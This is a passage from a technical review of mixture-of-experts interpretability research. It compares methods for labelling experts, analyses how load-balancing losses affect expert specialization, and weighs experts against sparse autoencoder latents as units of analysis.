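The test therefore shows that labels can predict routing on new text, but not how much else the expert does, because every sentence was written to fit a label. A label that described only one of an expert's ten uses could pass. The test also estimates the expert's direct effect on the target without removing the expert to see what changes.

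### Narrow tasks or several narrow topics?

Herbst and colleagues describe four kinds of role: building words from pieces, continuing grammatical structures, supplying subject knowledge, and enforcing formatting rules. The LaTeX expert, in OLMoE's last layer, promotes closing braces, and its label had a perfect score. Another expert promotes the vocabulary of role-playing games, such as "spell", "raid" and "dungeon", although the router mostly sends it common words such as "and", "of" and "into".

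To support the examples with numbers, they grouped the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar words. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how far each expert's distribution over the clusters differed from the layer's average. One version of the score uses the tokens the expert receives, and the other uses the words it promotes.

| Expert in OLMoE | Received tokens, 10 clusters | Received tokens, 5,000 clusters | Promoted words, 10 clusters | Promoted words, 5,000 clusters |
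|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Letter sequences in names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

In late layers as a whole, the scores for promoted words were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with ten. Herbst and colleagues conclude that these experts perform precise tasks instead of covering broad domains.

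The result is good evidence against broad domains, but an expert with many unrelated topics would produce the same pattern. Suppose there are ten equally common broad clusters, each containing 500 narrow ones. An expert that promotes words from one narrow cluster in each broad cluster would score 0 on the broad division and about 0.99 on the narrow one, so it would look highly specialized despite having ten unrelated topics. Some of the increase is also automatic, because dividing clusters more finely tends to raise this kind of score for any expert with uneven preferences.

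### Two ways to divide micro-domains

Lasy and colleagues note that text contains far more micro-domains than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. The question is whether those micro-domains are related. Under the domain specialization hypothesis, an expert handles similar micro-domains, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, so a phrase like "medical text" can describe it. Under the superposed specialization hypothesis, an expert handles mostly unrelated micro-domains, much as a polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated features.

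They give two theoretical reasons to expect superposed specialization. The first is that features sharing an expert's neurons interfere when the expert has to process them at the same time. Anatomy and diseases often come up together, so they would often interfere if one expert handled both. C preprocessor directives and spices, which they found in the same expert, almost never appear together, so they rarely interfere. The second reason is that if a training batch covers only a few subjects, the load-balancing loss pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts.

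The interference argument leaves out that similar micro-domains may need similar processing, so keeping them together could let them reuse the same neurons. Whether this benefit outweighs the interference is an empirical question.

### Counting an expert's topics

Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream to estimate how much each latent helps an expert to be selected. Suppose the router picks two experts, and expert A scores 3.0 while the others score 4.1, 2.5 and 1.0. To be selected, A has to score above 2.5, so its margin is 0.5. If a latent contributes 0.8 to that margin, A would fall short by 0.3 without it. A latent's rating for an expert is its average positive contribution on tokens where the expert runs, minus the average on tokens where it doesn't.

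They took the 20 highest-rated latents for each expert, had a language model describe each latent, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single domain should have all 20 latents in one cluster. An expert's latents fell into 11.3 clusters on average in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Twenty latents assigned at random to 50 equal clusters would fall into about 16.6.

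Experts are therefore more coherent than random collections but far from having one topic each. They may be closer to random than they appear, because real clusters are rarely equal in size. For example, if five of the 50 clusters held half the latents, the random figure would fall to about 13.4. Shuffling the actual latents among the experts would give a better baseline.

Other choices probably raise the count. Lasy and colleagues assign each latent to at most one expert, the one for which it has the highest rating. Suppose two experts both handle Python code, and every Python latent has a slightly higher rating for the first. The first expert gets all the Python latents, and the second expert's 20 places go to whatever else it responds to, so the second expert looks more mixed than it is. The rule might also lower some counts by removing general latents that many experts share. Repeating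 the count without the rule would show its overall effect.

The count also gives every latent equal weight. If one cluster accounted for 80% of an expert's selections and ten others shared the rest, the expert would still have 11 clusters. The clusters depend on how the descriptions are worded, so an expert that only closes brackets could appear to have three topics if it does so in LaTeX, C and JSON.

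These choices seem unlikely to make an expert with one topic appear to have eleven. The count uses only 640 of the 131,072 latents in the dictionary for gpt-oss-20b, so an expert with a single topic should usually have 20 related latents of its own. The mixed labels that Herbst and colleagues obtained also suggest that some experts combine unrelated things.

Another experiment provides weaker evidence. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, a classifier predicted routing with an F1 score of 0.28 using only the strongest latent on each token, 0.62 using eight latents and 0.79 using 128. Lasy and colleagues say this is consistent with experts having several meanings. But the strongest latent on a token may be unrelated to routing, so predicting routing even to an expert with one topic could require many latents.

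### Why good labels score badly

The *RouterInterp* method describes an expert using its 45 highest-rated latents. For each latent, it gives a language model passages where the latent is active, including some where the expert runs and some where it doesn't. The language model merges similar patterns and keeps distinct ones separate. The description of one randomly chosen expert, expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, covers words for injuries such as "bruised", technical and structured writing, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

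Lasy and colleagues tested these descriptions against labels from Herbst and colleagues' method, using the prompt that Herbst's team had used to write its labels. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| *RouterInterp* | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |

On OLMoE, 19% of the labels from Herbst's method scored exactly zero. The original paper reported scores above 0.8, but its test measured something different.

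Herbst and colleagues drew their positive cases from an expert's strongest contributions, while Lasy and colleagues, in *RouterInterp*, used any passage in which the router had sent the expert at least one token. The scorer in *RouterInterp* was also stricter about whether a token's context matched the description. Herbst's test had ten positive and ten negative cases, while *RouterInterp* used 15 positive and 85 negative, which is closer to how often an expert runs. A scorer that always answers "active" gets an F1 score of 0.67 on Herbst's test and 0.26 on *RouterInterp*'s.

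Suppose a label matches 90% of the passages where an expert is most active but only 50% of the ordinary ones, and also matches 20% of the negative passages. Its F1 score would depend on the test as follows.

| Positive passages | 10 positive, 10 negative | 15 positive, 85 negative |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest contributions | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary contributions | 0.59 | 0.38 |

The same label for the same expert can therefore score 0.86 in one paper's test and 0.38 in the other's. These rates are invented, but they show that the published scores don't contradict each other.

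The ranking of methods can depend on the share of positive cases in the test. On gpt-oss-20b, *RouterInterp* descriptions had an average precision of 0.47 and recall of 0.64. Descriptions based on whole passages, without the autoencoder, had a precision of 0.30 and recall of 0.81, and a lower F1 score. If half the cases were positive, the F1 scores would be about 0.72 for *RouterInterp* and 0.76 for the whole-passage descriptions. This conversion is rough because it treats the averages as if they came from a single expert. The ranking reverses because broad descriptions produce many false alarms when only 15% of cases are positive, and fewer when half are.

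The 15% test is a better guide to whether someone could use a description to predict routing in real text. On it, short labels do poorly, and even the best method, *RouterInterp*, does only moderately well. When the scorer matched a passage to a *RouterInterp* description, it was wrong slightly more often than right. Unreliable scoring doesn't seem to explain this, since in a check on 150 passages the scorer agreed with human raters 86% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

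Description length also affects the comparison. A label of at most 12 words cannot list ten topics, but a *RouterInterp* description can be as long as a paragraph. The whole-passage descriptions also had no 12-word limit, and they scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. Allowing more words may therefore explain part of the gain over Herbst's 0.38, but not the further increase to 0.49.

### What an expert writes

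Lasy and colleagues study why the router selects an expert, while Herbst and colleagues look mainly at the expert's output. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the study of outputs further with Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained sparse autoencoders, each with more than a million latents, on the summed expert outputs at three MoE layers. Each latent's input is a linear function of this sum, so they could calculate exactly how much each expert contributed to the latent.

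If three experts contribute 2.0, 0.7 and 0.3 to a latent on some token, their shares are 67%, 23% and 10%. The researchers combined these shares over 1.5 billion tokens and called an expert dominant for a latent if it supplied at least a fifth of the total. Between 85% and 93% of latents had one or two dominant experts. Different experts' sets of latents barely overlapped, and in each layer about 40% of expert pairs shared no latents.

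This division of labor doesn't by itself make an expert coherent, since an expert could dominate a thousand unrelated latents. To test for coherence, Zhuo and colleagues had GPT-5.5 describe up to 2,000 latents from each expert's set in layer 30. For four of the experts, they also had it judge how many of the latents fitted a theme.

| Theme | Share of the expert's latents | Share of other experts' latents |
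|---|---|---|
| Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Web front-end development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These experts are much more coherent than one would expect from the cluster counts in *RouterInterp*. But the four are illustrations rather than a random sample, and the same layer contains an expert labeled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness". The percentages also count every latent equally, however often it is active. A latent for a rare Java library counts as much as one for a common word, so much of the text the Java expert processes could still be unrelated to Java.

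For the algorithms-and-fitness expert, the answer depends heavily on whether one looks at inputs or outputs. The router sends it mostly words such as "the" and "and", and the algorithms theme was barely visible even after the researchers corrected for common words. One of the expert's latents is active only on the "<=" sign in a binary search. A list of tokens would include the sign but not explain why the expert responds to it.

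### Where both sides can be right

*RouterInterp* is more convincing about routing, because it tests ordinary tokens and finds many separate reasons for choosing the same expert. The examples from Herbst and colleagues are compatible with this, since their role-playing-game expert receives common words that reveal little about its function.

The probing results can be correct about neurons without contradicting superposed specialization. Chaudhari and colleagues found less superposition in toy experts, but as Lasy and colleagues point out, that finding concerns an expert's weights, and the router can still choose an expert with little superposition for several unrelated reasons. The probes would also miss some neurons that respond to unrelated things. Herbst and colleagues took their tokens for LaTeX concepts from arXiv papers and their tokens for code from GitHub. A neuron that responded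 to both import statements and spices would look like a nearly perfect detector of import statements, because the test would contain hardly any recipes.

The real disagreement is whether the expert as a whole does one job. An expert might receive tokens for many reasons but contribute strongly only for one particular task. A short label would then describe most of what it does, even if the label poorly predicted which tokens the expert receives. Or the expert might make moderate contributions on many unrelated topics, and the label would describe only its largest ones. In one passage that Herbst and colleagues print, an expert's contribution is 4.29 on the word "pricing" and between 1.21 and 1.68 on four other words. If ordinary contributions are typically a third as large as the peaks and far more numerous, a label based on the peaks could miss most of an expert's output.

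The number of experts may also matter. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, compared with 64 in OLMoE and 32 in gpt-oss-20b, so each of its experts has fewer micro-domains to cover. It had the best labels in Herbst's study and is the only model that Zhuo and colleagues examined, but Lasy and colleagues didn't test it. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from differences between the models. None of the three studies includes a model with more than about 50 billion parameters.

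Applying all three methods to the same layer would help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could also grade each label on tokens from every level of an expert's activity, as Yang and colleagues did for neurons, and weight each token by the size of the expert's output on it. This would give the share of an expert's output that its label accounts for, which none of the three papers reports.

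## Does balancing the load work against meaningful specialization?

Load balancing may partly determine how many topics an expert handles, even though its purpose has nothing to do with topics. Developers of MoE models nearly always add a load-balancing mechanism, which makes the router use all the experts about equally. Without one, routers tend to collapse, sending most tokens to a few experts.

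### Why routers collapse

At the start of training the experts are almost interchangeable, and by chance the router sends more tokens to some than to others. That early lead tends to grow because an expert learns only from the tokens it runs on. The rarely used experts stay close to their random starting weights, and nothing pushes the router to use them more.

Collapse also wastes hardware. Developers spread the experts of a large model over many processors, and each layer has to wait for the busiest one. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that hardware runs best with an even load, but the model may need uneven specialization.

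Shazeer and colleagues penalized uneven load, measured as the squared coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of the experts' estimated loads. They also set the router's starting weights so that the loads began nearly equal, because an overloaded expert could exhaust a processor's memory before the penalty took effect.

### The standard balancing loss

Most later models use a formula from the Switch Transformer, an MoE language model from Google. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, write it as

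L = N Σ fᵢPᵢ, summed over the experts,

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that it gives expert i before it drops all but the top k. Training multiplies L by a small weight, such as 0.01, and adds it to the prediction loss. With four experts and one expert per token, L might take these values:

| Routing | f | P | L |
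|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 |
| Uneven | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 2 |
| Collapsed | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |

The fractions in f come from counting tokens, and counts don't change smoothly with the router's weights, so training can act only through P. The slope of L with respect to Pᵢ is Nfᵢ. In the uneven case the slopes are 3, 1, 0 and 0, so training lowers the first expert's probability most and raises the probabilities of the two idle experts.

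*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) argues that if all the average probabilities are equal, L is the same however the tokens are divided, so the loss fails to push toward balance. But L still rises fastest with the overloaded expert's probability, so training would still lower that probability. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) notes the more basic flaw that balanced routing doesn't minimize L. Suppose the first of two experts has probabilities of 0.9, 0.49 and 0.49 on three tokens. It receives one token and the second expert receives two, yet L is 0.92, lower than the 1 of perfect balance. A low balancing loss is therefore only rough evidence of even use.

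### Common and rare concepts

Using all experts equally conflicts with giving each one a single concept, because some concepts are much more common than others. Suppose a layer has four experts and runs one per token, and the text covers four topics that make up 75%, 15%, 5% and 5% of tokens. If each expert must receive 25% of tokens, the common topic can fill three experts, but the other three topics have to share the fourth. The first three experts would each have a single topic, though someone following that topic would need to watch all three.

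With 20 experts, each would receive 5% of tokens, and the four topics could have 15, 3, 1 and 1 experts to themselves. Under strict balance, a topic can have its own expert only if it makes up at least one expert's share of the tokens. That share is 12.5% in OLMoE, and few concepts a person would name are that common. In PEER it is about 0.01%. This is a reason to prefer many small experts, and it doesn't depend on superposition.

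*Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) tests uneven frequencies on synthetic data by fitting 16 experts to data from fewer sources, which were equally common in one version and unequally common in the other. Without a balancing penalty, the effective number of experts in use (a count that gives less weight to rarely used experts) was 6.09 in the equal version and 3.82 in the unequal one, almost exactly the true values. A penalty for uneven use could make training fail more often, even when the sources were equally common, possibly because using all 16 experts equally would have meant splitting about six sources among them. These were simple linear experts, so the result is only suggestive for language models.

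### When a batch holds one topic

The balancing loss also depends on which tokens the counts cover. In large training runs, each processor calculates the loss only on its own micro-batch of a few passages, which often come from a single domain.

Suppose one processor has a passage of code and another has a legal passage, and the router sends all the code to expert 1 and all the legal text to expert 2 with complete confidence. If L is calculated over both passages together, each expert has half the tokens and L is 1. If L is calculated separately on each processor, one expert has all the tokens and L is 2, the value for total collapse with two experts. The per-processor loss therefore penalizes perfect specialization by topic as heavily as collapse.

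Small-scale balancing doesn't penalize sorting by kind of word the way it penalizes sorting by topic, because almost every passage contains articles, verbs and punctuation. A router can send each kind to its own expert and still keep the load even within every passage. Qiu and colleagues think this partly explains why researchers had found routing by token but not by topic in models such as Mixtral. *OLMoE* attributed that result to upcycling. *RouterInterp* also uses small-scale balancing to explain why experts cover unrelated subjects, but doesn't test the explanation experimentally.

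Qiu and colleagues changed the calculation so that processors pool their counts, which requires each to send only one number per expert. The table compares perplexity when balancing covered few passages with perplexity when it covered many.

| Model and training data | Few passages | Perplexity | Many passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B parameters, 120B tokens | 4 | 8.167 | 512 | 8.038 |
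| 3.4B parameters, 400B tokens | 4 | 7.347 | 512 | 7.198 |
| 15B parameters, 400B tokens | 16 | 5.778 | 512 | 5.603 |
| 43B parameters, 120B tokens | 8 | 5.862 | 128 | 5.779 |

Pooling also counts more tokens, which could help just by making the estimates less noisy. To rule this out, the team calculated the frequencies from a random sample of the whole batch that was no larger than a micro-batch. Perplexity in the first setting was 8.041, almost as good as with full pooling, so the benefit came from the variety of the text. Weakening the micro-batch loss hardly helped, giving a perplexity of 8.154 at half the weight and 8.159 at an eighth.

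The timing of the switch to balancing over more passages also mattered. In runs of 100,000 steps, balancing over 512 passages from the start gave a perplexity of 7.199, and balancing over two throughout gave 7.383. Switching from two to 512 after 10,000 steps gave 7.283, which closed just over half of the gap even though 90% of the training remained. Later switches gained less. This fits the earlier finding that routing settles early in training.

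The wider balancing also produced experts that favored particular domains. With micro-batch balancing, no expert ran on more than 15% of tokens in code or mathematics, whereas with pooled counts, many ran on more than 20% of the mathematical tokens. Three collections of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, and few of these were among the most used for code.

*MoE Routing Testbed* compares 98 ways of balancing the load in a small model trained on Wikipedia in eight languages. It measures routing purity, the share of an expert's tokens that come from its main language, averaged over experts and counting only tokens specific to a language. When the load was balanced within each passage, purity rose only as the experts were used less evenly. When it was balanced across more passages, the router could have both high purity and fairly even use of experts. The choice among four balancing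 methods mattered much less than the number of passages. Balancing across more passages also lowered the loss of a model with 9.6 billion parameters, particularly on mathematics and arXiv papers, even though the experts were used equally evenly in every run.

The researchers also reserved four experts for each language. Forcing every token to follow this plan gave the worst loss, but forcing only the half most clearly tied to a language did better than any learned router. Ordinary training had missed an arrangement that was both easier to interpret and better at prediction. However, the researchers made the eight languages equally common to keep balance from conflicting with specialization, so the experiment can't show what happens to rare topics.

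Balancing over varied text permits specialization because an expert's surplus of tokens in one domain can offset a shortage in another. *Relax Within, Balance Across* (2026) treats this as a fault in models that process both images and text. If half the tokens are from images, an expert that receives 40% of the image tokens and 10% of the text tokens has exactly the average load in a four-expert layer. The paper penalizes uneven use within images and within text separately, which would discourage experts from specializing in either one, though someone interpreting the model might hope to find such experts.

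### Balancing with a bias

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, replaced the balancing loss with a bias for each expert, which the router adds to the expert's score when choosing the top k. After each batch, the bias falls by a fixed step if the expert received more tokens than average and rises by the same step if it received fewer. The gate that weights each expert's output still uses the original score.

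Suppose experts A and B score 0.60 and 0.50 on a token, and only one can run. If A is overloaded and B is underused, each batch lowers A's bias and raises B's by 0.001. The gap shrinks by 0.002 per batch, so B overtakes A after 51 batches, though its gate is still based on 0.50. Because each expert's bias is the same for every token, tokens with close scores switch experts first, while those with a large gap keep the same expert. But anyone interpreting the router's choice needs to remember that it may have selected B partly because A was overloaded.

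The method lowered perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50 in a model with 1 billion parameters and from 7.97 to 7.92 in one with 3 billion. The busiest expert's load fell from 72% above average to 4% in the smaller model, and from 52% to 4% in the larger one. The method therefore removes a source of interference with the prediction loss, but it also evens out how much each expert is used, so rare topics still have to share experts.

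Much of the bias method's advantage probably comes from covering the whole batch. When Qiu and colleagues updated the biases from only four passages, perplexity was 8.521, worse than the 8.167 with the ordinary loss. With 512 passages, the two methods scored 8.080 and 8.038, respectively. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives similar evidence. In 1-billion-parameter models, using a loss to balance each passage gave a validation loss of 2.258, while the bias method and a balancing loss over the whole batch both gave 2.253. In 3-billion-parameter models, the figures were 2.085, 2.080 and 2.080.

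The DeepSeek report also plots how heavily two 16-billion-parameter models use each expert on three parts of the Pile. Expert use differed more between domains in the model with biases than in the one with a balancing loss. However, the models differed in both the method and the scope of balancing, and the other results suggest that scope was the main cause of the contrast.

After training, a surge of requests about one subject can overload the few experts that specialize in it. DeepSeek handles this by running extra copies of experts. It also keeps a sequence-wise loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a passage.

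The method may not suit designs with very many experts. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that with a step of 0.001, the value Wang, Gao and colleagues preferred, the load became drastically less balanced as the total number of experts grew.

### Losses that push experts apart

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, argue that balancing makes experts resemble one another during fine-tuning, when the data covers a narrow range of subjects. The balancing loss sends some tokens to experts that don't suit them, and those experts then learn from them. As the experts become more alike, the router has less basis for choosing between them, so its scores become more uniform, which mixes the tokens further.

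One approach keeps the balancing loss and adds two more. The orthogonality loss compares the outputs of experts that run on the same token and penalizes any overlap in direction. It penalizes outputs of (1, 0) and (1, 1), but not (1, 0) and (0, 1). The variance loss favors routing scores that differ between tokens for each expert. An expert that scores 0.25 on each of four tokens has zero variance, while one that scores 1 on a single token and 0 on the rest has a variance of about 0.19. Both have the same average score, so routing can be decisive while the load stays even.

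Guo and colleagues report that the two added losses reduced overlap between experts by up to 45%, raised the variance of routing scores by more than 150% and improved benchmark results by up to 23.79%, without making the load less even. But neither loss requires an expert to represent only one concept. Two experts' outputs could be perpendicular on every token they share, even if each expert handled ten unrelated subjects.

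*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that perfect balance and strong separation can coexist when one expert runs per token, by showing that a suitable division of tokens into equal groups exists. Since topics differ in size, those groups need not match anything a person would recognize.

### Monet's two losses

Monet has a uniformity loss, which encourages the router to use all the parts equally, and an ambiguity loss, which is 1 minus the largest gate, averaged over tokens and heads. Park and colleagues wanted routing to be even across tokens but concentrated for each token.

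Suppose a list has four parts, and each of four tokens has a gate of 0.7 for a different part and 0.1 for each of the other three. Every part then has an average gate of 0.25, so use is even, and the ambiguity loss is 0.3. If every gate were 0.25 instead, use would be just as even, but the ambiguity loss would be 0.75.

Park and colleagues tested several weights on the 1.4B model, always using the same weight for both losses.

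| Weight of both losses | Uniformity loss | Ambiguity loss | Five-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.433 | 0.611 | 0.505 |
| 0.0002 | 6.347 | 0.584 | 0.505 |
| 0.001 (chosen) | 6.280 | 0.497 | 0.510 |
| 0.005 | 6.262 | 0.260 | 0.502 |

With 512 parts, the lowest possible uniformity loss is ln 512, or about 6.238. Use was therefore fairly even without either loss, probably because Monet normalizes the router's scores over each batch, as query batch normalization does in product-key memories. The router's decisiveness changed more, with the average top gate rising from 0.39 with no added loss to 0.74 with the largest weight.

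Accuracy varied by less than a percentage point, so designers seem free to choose the weight for interpretability. But the ablation didn't test whether the experts became easier to describe, and it can't separate the effects of the losses because they share a weight. The model with the largest weight would be especially interesting to inspect, since fewer of its parts have substantial gates on each token.

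### Specialization without a test of meaning

No published study appears to have varied the balancing method and measured how well people or language models could describe the experts. Qiu and colleagues call their specialization interpretable, but acknowledge that they mainly measured how often experts ran in each domain. That measure, like OLMoE's domain specialization, doesn't show whether most of an expert's tokens come from other domains. Routing purity avoids that problem, but when the languages use different scripts, a router could achieve high purity just by recognizing characters.

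The toy models in the paper by Chaudhari and colleagues don't help show whether balancing works against specialization, because the paper contradicts itself about whether its main comparison used a balancing loss. A direct test would be to train two language models that differ only in how many passages the load is balanced over, then count the unrelated topics per expert as *RouterInterp* does. If balancing over fewer passages causes experts to mix topics, the model balanced over more passages should have a lower count.

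### How much work does an expert need?

The case for balancing is that an unused expert can't specialize in anything. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) argues more mildly that rarely used experts receive too little training signal, but warns that strong balancing can harm the main task. Chaudhari and colleagues' toy models tended to reach a lower loss when they spread inputs over more experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues, by contrast, take their standing committees as a sign that equal-use losses may work against the way models naturally organize themselves.

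The problem of unused experts justifies a minimum load for each expert, but not an equal load. In the smallest model of Qiu and colleagues, four of 64 experts run on each token, so the average expert processes 7.5 billion of the 120 billion training tokens. An expert with a tenth of that load would still process 750 million. In a PEER layer with a million experts, a tenth of the average load would be only about 1.5 million tokens. The risk of undertraining is therefore greater, although each PEER expert is a single neuron and has far less to learn.

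Sending more tokens to an expert devoted to a rare concept doesn't necessarily give it more relevant training data. If the concept accounts for 0.1% of the text, only 120 million of those 120 billion tokens are about it. Once the expert receives all of them, balancing can only add tokens about something else.

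## Are experts better units of analysis than sparse autoencoder latents?

A researcher who wants units that are easier to interpret than neurons can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on an ordinary model and study its latents, without redesigning the model. Models built for interpretable experts have tended to predict text or answer questions somewhat worse than the best competing models, so the case for them depends on what advantages experts have over latents.

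### One direction in, one direction out

The closest relative of a single-neuron expert is a latent in a transcoder. An SAE takes in a vector and reconstructs the same vector, whereas a transcoder takes in a feed-forward layer's input and predicts the layer's output. Each latent or expert contributes one term to that output:

- transcoder latent: ReLU(e · x + b) d
- PEER expert: g(x) σ(u · x) v

The latent and the expert both measure how far the token's vector x points along one direction (e for the latent, u for the expert) and then add a multiple of another fixed direction (d for the latent, v for the expert). Only a small share of latents or experts is active on any token. The expert's gate g(x) depends on how competing experts score, so u alone doesn't determine when the expert contributes. Latents in many SAEs and transcoders have a similar dependence because these models keep only the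 k largest latents.

The resemblance does not hold for larger experts. A horizontal Monet expert has 16 neurons and can write in up to 16 independent directions, so its label has to cover more than a latent's label does.

A transcoder also differs from the experts because it only approximates the layer's output. Suppose the layer outputs (2.0, 1.0) on some token and the active latents add up to (1.8, 0.7). No latent accounts for the missing (0.2, 0.3), which later layers may use. The selected experts' outputs add up to exactly (2.0, 1.0), because the layer computes its output by adding them.

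The parts of an exact sum can still be uninterpretable. A dense layer's output is also an exact sum of its neurons' contributions, so the ordinary neurons that SAEs were meant to replace have the same advantage over latents as experts do.

### What the direct comparisons hold equal

Park and colleagues compared Monet with Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They replaced Gemma's activations, either at the feed-forward outputs or in the residual stream, with reconstructions from a published collection of SAEs with 65,000 latents each. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on three of the eight benchmarks and the average over all eight.

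| Benchmark | Gemma 2 | SAEs on feed-forward outputs | SAEs on residual stream | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.432 | 0.325 | 0.254 | 0.25 |
| HellaSwag | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.259 | 0.25 |
| PIQA | 0.792 | 0.723 | 0.506 | 0.50 |
| Average of eight | 0.571 | 0.473 | 0.337 | 0.32 |

With SAEs in the residual stream, Gemma did little better than guessing. The largest vertical Monet averaged 0.511, better than Gemma with either set of SAEs but worse than Gemma without them.

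This comparison controls for very little, since Gemma had trained on 20 times as much text as Monet and the models also differ in size and data. It also measures how much a model's score falls when it is run through its SAEs, not how readable the latents are. Only inspecting the latents leaves Gemma's score at 0.571. The drop still indicates how much of the information Gemma relies on is missing from the latents.

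Yang and colleagues compared the readability of MoE-X neurons and SAE latents in the test of automated descriptions. Their small MoE-X language model matched an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, and their medium one did better. But MoE-X medium uses more than four times as many parameters per token as GPT-2 small, and the comparison doesn't include an SAE trained on GPT-2 medium. It also compares SAE latents from the residual stream after layer 8, which includes the output of every earlier layer, with MoE-X neurons from a single feed-forward layer.

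On chess, MoE-X also beat GPT-2 combined with an SAE when the total number of parameters was equal. But the SAE had only a quarter as many latents as the main version of MoE-X has neurons, which put the SAE at a disadvantage on coverage. The best SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained on their own chess model scored slightly higher than MoE-X on both measures. Those scores come from different models, but they make it hard to conclude that MoE-X is clearly better than SAEs.

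Mankash and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They trained SAEs on the update that each feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, the same vector whose coordinates they scored. Each SAE had 12,288 latents and kept 38 active per token, matching the number of experts that run in a Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE) layer. They also used the same procedure to write and grade all the descriptions.

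| Units | Specificity |
|---|---|
| Dense model, output coordinates | 0.375 |
| Dense model, SAE latents | 0.489 |
| MoWE, output coordinates | 0.523 |
| MoWE, SAE latents | 0.556 |

MoWE's coordinates and the dense model's latents are roughly equal in readability, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.002 to 0.070. MoWE has far fewer units, with 14,592 coordinates across its 19 layers compared with 233,472 latents. Its coordinates had a clearer lead (0.257 to 0.155) in the ten-layer pilot, which used an earlier measure of readability.

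MoWE's SAE latents scored higher than the dense model's, and this time the interval for the difference excludes zero (0.027 to 0.110). A readable architecture and an SAE can therefore complement each other. The SAE added 0.033 to MoWE's score and 0.114 to the dense model's, which suggests that MoWE's coordinates already contained much of the structure that an SAE would otherwise need to extract.

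The comparison lacks an SAE trained on the standard MoE model, which predicted text much better than either of the others. If that SAE's latents also scored around 0.5, a developer could use the better model and still have interpretable units.

### Experts inside the dictionary

Other designs mix the two approaches. Switch SAEs, which Mudide and colleagues introduced in 2024, split an SAE's dictionary into several smaller ones that serve as experts. This lets the total dictionary grow with little added computation. Running one of eight dictionaries with 4,096 latents each takes about an eighth of the computation of running a single dictionary with 32,768 latents, not counting the router. Researchers still interpret the latents rather than the experts. The split could create duplicates, because a feature that occurs in vectors sent to different dictionaries needs a latent in each of them.

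Oldfield and colleagues' Mixture of Decoders layer uses experts as the units of a transcoder, so it can have approximation errors. But its full-rank experts can write in many directions, while an ordinary transcoder latent always writes in the same one. One expert can therefore imitate a more complicated part of the original computation, though that part would be harder for a person to summarize than a single direction.

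### Dog, cat and bird

The main objection to built-in units is the one that a commenter on *Interpretable by Construction* raised: training a model to predict text may reward it for hiding meanings in combinations of units. In the commenter's example, two units have three meanings:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | dog |
| 0 | 10 | cat |
| 10 | 10 | bird |

The next layer can easily tell all three apart. If a and b are the activations of the two units, three neurons could compute ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a + b − 10). Their values are 10, 0 and 0 for a dog, 0, 10 and 0 for a cat, and 0, 0 and 10 for a bird.

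The model has gained a concept without using another unit. Limiting how many experts run doesn't prevent this, since even 12 active experts form 66 pairs.

An SAE has less freedom than a layer trained on prediction because it has to reconstruct vectors that the model already produces. Suppose the model represents a dog as (1, 0, 0), a cat as (0, 1, 0) and a bird as (0, 0, 1). If the SAE used its dog and cat latents together for a bird, it would produce (1, 1, 0), which is a poor reconstruction, so it needs a third latent. A layer trained on prediction can learn its own vector for a bird, and (1, 1, 0) may work well.

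The commenter's proposed remedy, training the experts to match a larger model's predictions, therefore seems too loose. It constrains only the final output, not the vectors inside the model. Training each layer to match fixed activations would be stricter, but the result would be close to a set of transcoders, as the commenter recognizes.

Researchers could test for hidden meanings by removing the units in passages where both are active and measuring the effect. In a passage about birds, the third downstream neuron has a value of 10. Removing either unit lowers it to 0, and so does removing both. The separate effects add up to 20, but the combined effect is 10. Removing unit 2 also raises the first neuron from 0 to 10, so the model would start to treat the bird as a dog.

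If two experts have separate meanings, their effects should roughly add up even when they often run together, and removing one shouldn't introduce a new subject. Some interactions would still be compatible with separate meanings. For example, experts for legal text and for French might together promote French legal terms more than their separate effects would predict. Researchers would therefore need to compare each pair with randomly chosen pairs, and check whether both labels still fit the passages where the two experts run together. A MoWE layer has 294,528 pairs of experts, so researchers would probably start with the pairs that run together most often.

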